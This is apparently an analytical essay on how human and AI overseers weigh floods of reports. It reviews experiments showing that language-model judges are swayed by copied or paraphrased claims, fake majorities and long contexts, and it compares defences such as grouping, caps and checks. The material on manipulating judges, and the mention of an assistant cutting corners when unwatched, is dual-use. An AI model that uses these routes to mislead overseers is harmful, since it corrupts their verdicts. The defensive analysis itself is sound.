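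Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) adds that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. Such a ban made more sense in 2025, when AI involvement was a fair sign that a report was false. At curl in October 2026, it would have rejected every recent report, including the accurate ones.

### Banks that report too much

Banks also flood the authorities with reports, but to avoid fines rather than to collect bounties. Many countries require banks to report transactions that might be money laundering. A bank may have to pay a large fine if it misses a case, but it usually pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

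The economist Előd Takáts modelled the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). The argument runs as follows:

1. A bank monitors each transaction and forms an opinion, which the government can't see, of how suspicious it is.
2. The government has limited resources and uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate.
3. If the government later discovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.
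4. The higher the fine, the less suspicious a transaction has to be before the bank reports it.
5. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything. Its reports then tell the government no more than silence would, and the bank has no reason to monitor carefully.

More reports can lead to fewer discoveries. As an illustration, with figures that don't come from the paper, suppose that 1,000 of a million transactions are money laundering and that investigators can examine 1,000 reports.

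| | Cautious reporting | Defensive reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Real cases among them | 500 | 900 |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 333 | 18 |
| Real cases found in 1,000 random checks | 250 | 18 |

When banks report defensively, they report nearly twice as many real cases, but investigators find less than a tenth as many. A regulator that judged banks by how few real cases they failed to report would think the system had improved.

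Takáts found US evidence that fits the model. After penalties rose in the early 2000s, banks filed many more reports while prosecutors brought fewer money-laundering cases. This does not prove the model, because prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001, and nobody knows how much laundering there was.

A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, found that 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports prompted follow-up questions from law enforcement. The banks had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful, and the 4% figure probably understates how useful the reports are. Investigators can search the database for a suspect's name years later without contacting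 the bank, so a report that nobody reads on arrival may still help them. Neither the survey nor Takáts's evidence shows how many launderers escaped because investigators were busy with weak reports.

The model applies readily to AI companies. If a regulator fined them heavily for every incident they failed to report and never objected to trivial reports, they would have good reason to report everything. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. Both would make banks more selective, but a fine that is too low gives a bank little reason to report at all.

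### Two papers a month

Researchers post papers on arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. Like systems that receive warnings, arXiv gets submissions that are easy to produce and has few people to review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Moderators used to step in when someone submitted far more papers than a person could practically write, but with AI that limit no longer held.

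On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month while it worked out a longer-term policy. Submissions count toward the limit even if moderators reject them, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. This makes sense because a bad paper takes up a moderator's time whether or not arXiv posts it.

The flood had already delayed good papers, sometimes by days or weeks. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and using a disproportionate share of moderators' time. ArXiv had tried other measures first. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work.

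SocArXiv, a smaller site for social scientists, tried a blunter method. Its director, Cohen (2026), wrote that from November 2025 the site turned away papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators, except some empirical research, which it considered case by case. This saved time by rejecting good papers on the subject along with bad ones. An overseer would be doing the same if it stopped reading complaints about file deletion because there were too many.

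ArXiv's cap treats subjects equally, but it limits each submitter rather than total submissions. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that members of large collaborations can therefore take turns submitting papers. Co-authors then act like the extra accounts in a Sybil attack, except that they are real people and break no rule.

In October, the first month of the cap, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If everyone kept to the limit, those came from at least 21,076 submitters. Submissions were 4.4% higher than in September, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3% a month. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed submissions, especially since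 they vary with the academic calendar.

The total number of papers is also a poor measure of success, because the cap was meant to divide moderators' time more fairly. Forty thousand papers from people who each send one may be easier to moderate than the same number from a few authors who split every study into several papers. A better test would be whether sound papers now wait less, and whether any researcher has had to hold back an urgent result until the following month.

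## How language models respond to the amount of evidence

An overseer with too few people to read seventy bug reports may ask a language model to read them and give a verdict. Training determines how strongly the model responds to evidence. Nobody sets this directly, the way a market designer sets b, so researchers have to infer it by changing what the model reads and recording how its answers change.

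### More examples, smaller steps

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a person who believes that life has no meaning. They then asked a new question and recorded the probability of the in-character answer. They modelled its log-odds as

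L₀ + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, L₀ is the model's starting log-odds, and γ and α are constants fitted to each model and character. (The full formula has another term for experiments that also altered the model's internal activity.)

The value of α shows which updating rule the model resembles. At α = 0, every example adds the same amount, as under the fixed rule. At α = 0.5, the formula matches the square-root rule. At α = 1, the number of examples makes no difference, as under the averaging rule when all signals agree. If γ is 1 and the model's belief starts at 1%, it passes 50% at the fifth example under the fixed rule and at the 22nd under the square-root rule.

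Bigelow and colleagues expected α to lie between 0 and 1 because earlier studies had found diminishing returns. The formula's predictions for settings left out of the fit correlated with the models' average answers at 0.97 or 0.98. The paper's text doesn't give the fitted values of α, so we know only that these models do something between adding up the evidence and averaging it. The models were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all released in 2024.

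Every example also pointed the same way, so the lead always equalled the volume. Each addition to the lead may have moved the models less than the one before, or the models may have given the same lead less weight as the volume grew. Only the second would make an overseer vulnerable to a flood of balanced evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) came closer to testing this, using web documents on contested yes-or-no questions. Models that had first read one document on each side changed their answers much less often than models that started with none, and needed more further documents to do so. Under a fixed rule, two equally strong opposing documents would have cancelled out. The result looks volume-adaptive, although one pair of documents is a small volume and the two may not have been equally persuasive.

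If a model is estimating a rate, new evidence should move its estimate less as evidence accumulates. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (March 2025) found that models learning from sequences of flips updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires in simple cases, and that errors in complex cases more likely came from poor starting beliefs. The models it tested were probably from 2024. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into its distance from an ideal Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. Longer contexts shrink the second part, but they don't turn a badly trained model into an ideal predictor.

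In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) directly measured the effect of a second message. Nine models worked on arithmetic problems while a calculator or a user proposed an answer. When two different messages supported the same answer, the second had less effect than it would have had alone. For messages of equal strength, the results imply that two messages moved the log-odds 1.3 to 1.6 times as far as one. Adding the effects would give 2, averaging them would give 1, and the square-root rule would give 1.4.

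Kawada and Kellis explain this as a kind of forgetting, in which the model keeps only part of its earlier belief each time it receives a new message. If it keeps half and each message adds 1 unit to the log-odds, the total shift is 1 unit after one message, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and it never exceeds 2. Because old evidence loses weight, the model never becomes hard to move, but whoever sends the last message has extra influence. Forgetting may not describe how models handle a long list of examples, because the experiment stopped at two messages and Bigelow and colleagues' formula puts no limit on the total shift.

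### Copies and confirmations

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether copied news reports persuade models. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, reported by invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no prior knowledge of the claims and accepted almost none of them without a report. The table shows the share they accepted.

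| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% |

An outlet's decision to reprint a story is too little evidence to justify a jump from 6% to 71%. With up to three copies, Llama and phi4 behaved as if they were adding up the evidence from each copy. With more copies, acceptance fell, which neither adding nor averaging would produce. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, because it still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Perhaps ten identical texts look suspicious. Both models date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop.

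For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% on the true-or-false question was not statistically significant. The effect was much larger when the model could also answer "unsure". It then accepted 11% of claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. It therefore gave copies some weight, but less than it gave to reports that looked independent.

The outlet names on the copies also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. This may help explain Kawada and Kellis's finding that models largely discounted an identical message from the same tool. Llama seems to have responded more to the number of outlets than to the number of texts, and anyone can increase the number of outlets by inventing them.

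Rewording makes copies harder to recognise. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answers. The documents were either distinct or all paraphrases of one original. The table shows how often each model changed its answer on a random sample of 200 questions.

| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
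| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed models' answers more often than distinct documents did, but it took more of them. When a model changed its answer, it had seen an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. Naphade concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus, as they would if they added up the evidence from every document without discounting copies. The paraphrases may instead have been more persuasive because a language model wrote them, while the distinct documents came straight from the web. In the experiments that began with one document on each side, Llama 3.1 70B gave distinct documents more weight than paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes did the reverse.

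Overseers who read news or public complaints will often encounter copies. A text-matching program by Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The program detected 92% of lightly edited reprints, but when three language models each reworded 200 articles, it detected none of the reworded versions.

### Reported majorities

A model may read that many people agree instead of reading many reports. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed a model among six other agents and varied how many of them shared an opinion. Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six agreed and 32.6% when only three did. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments as its benchmark. People in those experiments went along with a unanimous wrong majority on about 32% of critical trials, though the tasks were different.

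The fall from 69.9% to 32.6% could reflect either the number of agents who agreed, which fell from six to three, or their share of the group, which fell from 100% to 50%. An overseer that averaged would also have moved less. The sharp change between five agents and six suggests that the first dissenter mattered more than the loss of one supporter. A better test would compare three agents who all agree with six who all agree. Six should have a stronger effect if the overseer adds, and the same effect if it averages.

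In another version of the experiment, by contrast, Qwen2-72B's conformity rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when the majority shrank from six to five. Both models are from before 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

Models that reason before answering can also be swayed by claims about what most people think. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false claims that most people had chosen a particular answer, which was in fact wrong. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply on questions about which answer people prefer. On factual questions, reasoning models were less affected than ordinary ones. The models' reasoning often began with an independent judgement and then shifted towards the supposed majority's answer.

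A claim that most people agree gives the share of people who agree but not their number, so a model that trusts it is responding as an averaging overseer would. Trusting such claims also makes a model very easy to attack. Someone who wants the coding assistant withdrawn may not need thousands of accounts if one report that thousands of users have lost files has the same effect.

### Long contexts

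Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after long conversations or reading. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When another model tried to persuade them with relevant facts, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%.

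The models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, so later messages had less effect, as under a volume-adaptive rule. Their actions, such as which tools they chose, kept changing as the conversation went on. An overseer who watched only a judge's stated beliefs might therefore think the judge had settled while its behaviour was still changing.

Reading had smaller effects. After reading long texts, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. With conservative texts, the change generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, which is closer to adding up the evidence. With progressive texts, the models usually changed their positions early or not at all.

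In a follow-up on ten topics, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases after reading the blanked-out conservative texts, compared with 90% after reading the full versions. No rule that counts relevant evidence would predict so small a difference. The overall tone or framing of a text seems to have a separate effect, so deleting doubtful complaints from a judge's context might not fully undo their influence.

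These shifts may not grow forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared test models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, on the same conversations. The gap between them did not keep widening with each turn. This fits a model that forgets old messages as new ones arrive, but the comparison would miss any drift that a test model shared with GPT-4.1.

It is also unclear whether early or late evidence has more influence. Naphade found that Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the supporting document came first, while Kawada and Kellis found that later messages counted for more. Order makes no difference under the fixed, square-root and averaging rules. An overseer can check for order effects by shuffling the reports and asking for the verdict again.

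### Instructions and better models

If models give too much weight to copies, an overseer could tell them not to. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested this with models that normally preferred some kinds of source to others. Telling them to consider credibility and repetition made repeated claims less persuasive, but among the Llama models, only the largest returned to its original source preferences.

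Metales and colleagues added a note saying that all the copies were reprints of one story and counted as one source. The note did not significantly change the responses of Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the false claims fell from 76% to zero, well below the 64% it accepted after a single report with no note. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. The note therefore made it discount the original report as well as the copies. When a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%, so a sender could weaken real warnings by falsely labelling them as copies.

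A model may use evidence even when it can identify it as bad. Kawada and Kellis found that Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution to logic puzzles when asked to check them, then adopted every one when a message proposed it as the answer. Naphade found that asking models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average.

Some newer models do much better, at least when the prompt spells out how the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources about a yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. The table shows how much weight the models gave to three agreeing reports from one source, measured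 in independent reports.

| | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discounted reports by almost exactly the right amount, rather than simply adding or averaging them. Haiku gave repeated reports too much weight. When three reports were exact copies, it treated them as worth 2.9 independent reports, which would move a belief from 50% to 86% instead of 65%. Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol ran with some reasoning, while Haiku and Luna ran without it, which may explain part of the difference.

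An instruction to count each source only once made the two best models less accurate when the reports were independent. They followed it in all 744 such cases and discarded two-thirds of the evidence, which left them with a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Haiku less accurate with independent reports but more accurate with exact copies. An overseer should therefore test an instruction on its own model, with reports like those it expects to receive, before relying on it.

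Shao and colleagues tested whether models can use stated correlations between reports, but real reports don't come with that information. Metales and colleagues tested how models treat unlabelled copies, using models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest current models may also be good at spotting copies, but neither experiment shows this. Capability alone probably won't remove every bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were less affected by the order of two answers, although MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

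According to *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), Schuster and colleagues removed almost all of the effect of repetition on models by combining further training with a prompt about credibility. The paper proposes grouping records by source before giving them to the model, so that protection against repetition doesn't depend on how the model responds.

Metales and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea, in which a program removed detected copies before the judge read the evidence. In real news articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of copied lies before copies were removed and 9% afterward, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 accepted only 7% of copied lies after the removal, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 percentage points. In a simulated news stream, removing copies helped Gemini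 2.5 Flash less, because one report was usually enough to convince it. Removing copies didn't help any model when two sources agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

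## Rules that weigh signals by something other than their number

Removing copies before a judge reads them changes what the judge counts but not its updating rule. An overseer can also change the rule and weigh each signal by who sent it, who else agrees, what the sender stands to lose, or whether anyone has checked it. Most of these rules also exclude some people who have something true to report.

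### Grouping reports and capping sources

If one source sends 1,000 near-identical warnings about the coding assistant, a program can group reports that seem to share an origin and count each group as one signal. If the reports in a group are only partly alike, it can use the effective-number formula instead. A cap limits how much one source can add, even when all its reports are different.

Removing copies worked well for phi4 in the experiments on news reports. Caps have less direct evidence, but they make a useful guarantee possible. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes a rule for Community Notes, the system through which users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to misleading posts. The rule caps the weight of each rating, so it can test whether a decision to show a note would stand after one more hostile rating of maximum weight. In a replay of X's data, this test blocked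 53% of the notes that reached it. With the test, the rule showed 35,945 notes that X had not, and 85.8% of ratings from users who saw them at random were favourable. Without the test, it showed 139,019 such notes, and the favourable share fell to 82.7%.

An overseer that caps each source's influence can make a similar calculation. If no source can add more than 0.5 to the log-odds, moving the belief from 10% to 90% takes at least nine sources. But one sender could easily pose as nine sources if accounts are free and the sender rewords the copies.

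A sender can also use grouping to make honest users' reports count for less. If ten people report a real deletion and a forger imitates their wording a thousand times, a program that groups by wording may count all 1,010 reports as one. The best defense is to group reports by the event they describe. Ten reports with different session logs describe ten events, even if the wording is similar, while a thousand reports with no log can share one group. The forger would then have to invent sessions that match the company's records.

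### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (2022) set out the rating model that is still at its core. A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts the rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

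Here μ is a general baseline and i_u is the generosity of rater u. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single axis, which the algorithm infers from who tends to agree with whom. The note's intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the rater's generosity and the viewpoint shared by rater and note.

Suppose two raters have factors of 0.8 and −0.8, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for both. If the first calls a note helpful and the second calls it unhelpful, a note factor of 0.625 and an intercept of 0.2 fit both ratings exactly. If both call it helpful, the note's factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.7. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X marks a note as unhelpful if its intercept is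 −0.08 or below. Notes between the two cut-offs need more ratings.

In practice the algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Laprevotte shows that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no support:

i_n = r × k/(k + 8.97).

Here k is the number of ratings and r is the average part of a rating that the rater's generosity and viewpoint don't explain. To reach 0.40, a note needs an r of 0.76 with 10 ratings, but only 0.47 with 50 and 0.42 with 200. With the raters in the example, a note needs at least 12 ratings to reach 0.40, even if every rater approves.

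Volume still matters in Community Notes, because its score behaves like the averaging rule with imaginary signals. One result is that a mildly favourable rating can disqualify a note that barely qualifies. For example, a "somewhat helpful" rating from a rater whose usual level is 0.3 counts as only 0.2 in an average that has to stay near 0.40.

Notes reduce the spread of misleading posts after the notes appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023 and compared those that received notes with weighted averages of similar posts that didn't. Notes cut later reposts by 45.7% but reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.4%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposting had already happened when the note appeared.

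Many helpful notes never appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X had published 8.3% of proposed notes by January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Laprevotte put the share at about 11% between November 2025 and August 2026. Laprevotte also examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the 0.40 test, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, so waiting would not have helped them.

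Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as X's real ones, it suppressed more than 40%, even though every rater was honest. They then added bad raters, who marked down any note they thought helpful. Once these made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters didn't need to coordinate. The algorithm normally removes raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus, but by then the bad raters had shifted the consensus.

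Twelve percent of raters would be a huge number of people on X, and the simulation covered only the core of a system that now has other parts. Blocking one chosen note takes far fewer raters. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of its targets. Laprevotte proposes showing a note if its ratings are at least as strong on eight measures as those of five notes X has already shown. This rule cut the share suppressed to 5.6%, but it raised the share of chosen notes that five accounts working together could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. Accounts can also build a history on one side of the axis and then fake agreement with the other.

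By 2026, AI was writing many of the notes on Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June, though people still rated them all. The number of helpful notes per day had risen 86% since the first AI writers arrived in September 2025. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. One of the models behind X's writer learned from what raters had previously liked. That probably makes its notes clearer and better sourced, but it also trains the model to win agreement, which is slightly different from being right.

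More notes didn't solve the problem on divisive subjects. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it had identified about the US midterms. Meta began testing its own version in 16 Latin American countries in September. In March, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* had warned that a single axis can miss the divisions that matter in a country, so a note can win agreement among majority groups while misleading people about a minority.

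An AI overseer could ask for agreement between groups such as the assistant's loyal customers and its habitual critics. A warning that both groups support is much harder to dismiss as a campaign. But a fault may affect only one group. If the assistant deletes files only on an operating system that few of the loyal customers use, their silence is almost no evidence against the fault. So agreement between groups should raise the overseer's confidence, but the overseer shouldn't require it before taking a warning seriously.

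### Track records and newcomers

The overseer might instead trust people who have been right before. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami designed such a rule for sites that recommend films, books or articles, borrowing the idea from prediction markets. When someone rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved its prediction. Once the true answer is known, the system credits the rater if the move reduced the error and debits the rater if it increased the error. A rater's next move can do no more harm than their accumulated credit plus a small allowance, c/n.

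Here n is the number of fake identities the designer wants to withstand, and c is the total damage they may do. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each newcomer can do at most 0.001 units of damage before earning any credit. A thousand fakes can together do up to one unit of net damage, and ten thousand can do up to ten.

This protection also makes the system ignore most of what honest newcomers say at first, because an expert and a lucky guesser look the same until they have rated many items. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each genuine rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, and that in the worst case no equally robust system can do fundamentally better. With c = 1, preparing for a million fakes instead of a thousand roughly doubles the loss. If the number of fakes has no limit, the system has to discard everything that genuine raters say.

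Friedman and Resnick reached a similar conclusion about cooperation between strangers in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people who cheat can return under a new name, so established members treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have earned good standing. If a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation than this one. Bad senders can evade bans in the same way. The Linux news site LWN reports that curl tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.

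Starting everyone at a low weight helps only if accounts are scarce. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes such a system for knowledge bases that AI agents edit, acknowledges that enough new accounts can outweigh established members and that a waiting period barely hinders a patient attacker. Someone can also build trust with many small, accurate reports and then use it to pass off one important lie. Resnick and Sami's limit applies to net damage, so it does little to protect an overseer if the accurate reports concerned spelling mistakes and the lie concealed a dangerous fault.

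Community Notes uses track records to decide how much its AI writers may submit. A new writer must first produce 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks. Its daily limit then depends on its success rate, which counts notes shown minus notes judged unhelpful. A writer with a 10% rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate can submit 500. Miller and colleagues report that of 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 went on to publish, 15 passed but never published, 13 never finished their 50 notes, and only five failed the quality check. Requiring 50 trial notes may be fair for a program that can write all day, but an engineer who has found one serious fault in ten years would not have 50 other warnings to submit first.

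Track records therefore make the most sense for claims that nobody can check. If an overseer can test a claim directly, the result is nearly as informative when the sender is unknown. Friedman and Resnick also suggest a way to reduce the need for distrust: a trusted body gives each person a single anonymous identifier that they can't replace. An AI company could offer this to its staff, since it knows who they are. An employee could then send a warning anonymously but couldn't pose as several people.

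### Making reporters stake something

Markets discourage false signals by making traders pay for them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) suggests that new users could pay a deposit large enough to cover any damage they might do, and get it back if things go well. An overseer could similarly take a deposit from anyone who raises a warning and return it after confirming the warning.

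Britain's employment tribunal fees suggest who would stop reporting if they had to pay a fee. The government began charging people to bring claims, partly to deter weak ones. Claimants who won could recover the fee, so it worked somewhat like a deposit. Claims fell by 66–70% over the long term, according to *Sarah Bowen reviews the Supreme Court’s landmark decision*. The success rate barely changed, according to New Law Journal's *Employment fees*, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. The UK Supreme Court, which struck the fees down in 2017, noted that claims for small sums and claims that didn't seek money fell the most.

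Safety warnings resemble the claims that fell most, because the person who sends one usually gains nothing. If the deposit is $20 and a user thinks the overseer has a 60% chance of confirming the fault, the user expects to lose $8 by sending a warning. A competitor who expects to make $1 million by forging 22 warnings would lose only $440. To deter that competitor, the deposit would have to exceed $45,000 per warning, and hardly any honest user would pay that. A developer that keeps the deposit whenever it rejects a warning also has a reason to reject more of them.

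The best reply is to have people stake something everyone has in equal amounts. Each user could get three priority flags a quarter and lose one whenever a check finds that a flagged report was careless or invented. Poor users could then warn as easily as rich ones, and no one would lose a flag for an honest mistake. This works only if people can't get more flags by opening more accounts.

### Letting volume choose what to check

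An overseer can also use the volume of signals to decide what to investigate, and change its belief only when an investigation produces a finding. If it received a thousand complaints about deleted files, it would have someone check the command logs and would base any change in its belief on what the logs showed.

Community Notes already separates these steps. Users can request a note on a post or ask X's chatbot whether the post is true, and these requests determine which posts the AI writers see. The requests don't affect which notes appear, because ratings decide that. The rating step still counts opinions, though, and an overseer would need a real check instead.

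Requiring more signals before acting leaves fewer posts to consider. Of the four feeds that Miller and colleagues describe, the smallest requires several explicit requests for a note on the same post.

| | Smallest feed | Largest feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 428 | 24,389 |
| Share of posts with a human-written helpful note that the feed includes | 24.3% | 73.4% |
| Median age of a post on arrival | 604 minutes | 185 minutes |

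The smallest feed wastes less of the writers' time, but it misses three-quarters of the relevant posts and receives the typical post about seven hours later than the largest feed does.

Under this arrangement, a flood of reports can't change a belief directly, but it can affect what investigators check. Someone who wants to hide a file-deletion fault can send thousands of complaints about slow responses. Faults that users don't notice also never reach the top of the list. With 20 checks a week, an overseer could give ten to the most-reported problems, five to randomly chosen reports, and five to random sessions that nobody has complained about. If 70 reports arrive in a week, each has about a 7% chance of being one of the five chosen at random, so the random checks do little to protect any one report. But they give the overseer an estimate of the failure rate that no sender can easily distort.

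Some faults, such as a subtle tendency to cut corners when unwatched, have no decisive check. If only findings count, the overseer will never change its mind about them. It could instead let unchecked reports raise the log-odds by at most 1 in total. A belief of 10% could then rise to 23%, enough to justify more monitoring but too little to persuade the overseer that the fault is real.

### A fast path for one severe warning

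If an overseer ranks warnings by the number of reports behind them, a warning backed by a single report comes last, even if it is the most important one. A fast path would send that report straight to someone who can test it.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Curl's maintainers picked one serious flaw out of the many reports they received and brought a release forward to fix it, but that is a single case. In its comments to the Oversight Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers. One version would approve their notes automatically, which is a poor model for an overseer because nobody checks the notes. In another, fact-checkers would check one another's notes, which is closer to what a fast path needs.

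If senders can enter the fast path by claiming that a problem is severe, they will all do it. LWN's article on curl includes the complaint that "every report is labeled critical". To enter, senders should therefore have to supply something that someone can test quickly, such as a session number, a command that reproduces the fault, or the location of a log. Reports that pass can then be ranked by claimed severity. A forger can still waste a few minutes of someone's time, but a program could do much of the sorting by checking whether the session exists.

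The fast path also needs someone who is free to run the check and doesn't depend on the product's success, because an insider may be reporting the team that would otherwise investigate.

### Four cases

To compare the rules, suppose an overseer starts with a 10% belief that the coding assistant deletes files it shouldn't, or log-odds of −2.20. A single report is worth 0.1 in log-odds. The rules then work as follows:

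- The fixed rule divides the lead by 10.
- The volume-adaptive rule divides the lead by 10 + 0.1V, where V is the number of signals.
- Grouping and capping uses the fixed rule, but counts copies as one report and lets no source add or subtract more than 0.5.
- Cross-group agreement sorts users into two groups. If both lean the same way, it counts twice the smaller lead and divides by 10. Otherwise the belief stays put.
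- Checks first ignores reports until someone runs a test that detects a real fault 90% of the time and wrongly finds one 1% of the time.

In the first case, one monitor sends an all-clear every day for 200 days. An update then introduces a fault, and 100 separate users, 50 from each group, report it. In the second, there is no fault, and one source sends 1,000 copies of a false warning. In the third, there is no monitor, and 5,000 forged warnings and 5,000 forged all-clears arrive before the 100 genuine reports. In the fourth, one insider reports a real fault and says which log to read. The table gives the final belief in each case, assuming that any check gives the right answer.

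| Case | Fixed | Volume-adaptive | Grouping and capping | Cross-group agreement | Checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users after a quiet spell | 0.0005% | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.96% | 91% |
| 1,000 copies, no fault | near certainty | 99.9% | 11% | 10% | 1% |
| Balanced flood, then 100 users | 99.96% | 11% | 99.96% | 99.96% | 91% |
| One insider | 11% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 10%, or 91% with a fast path |

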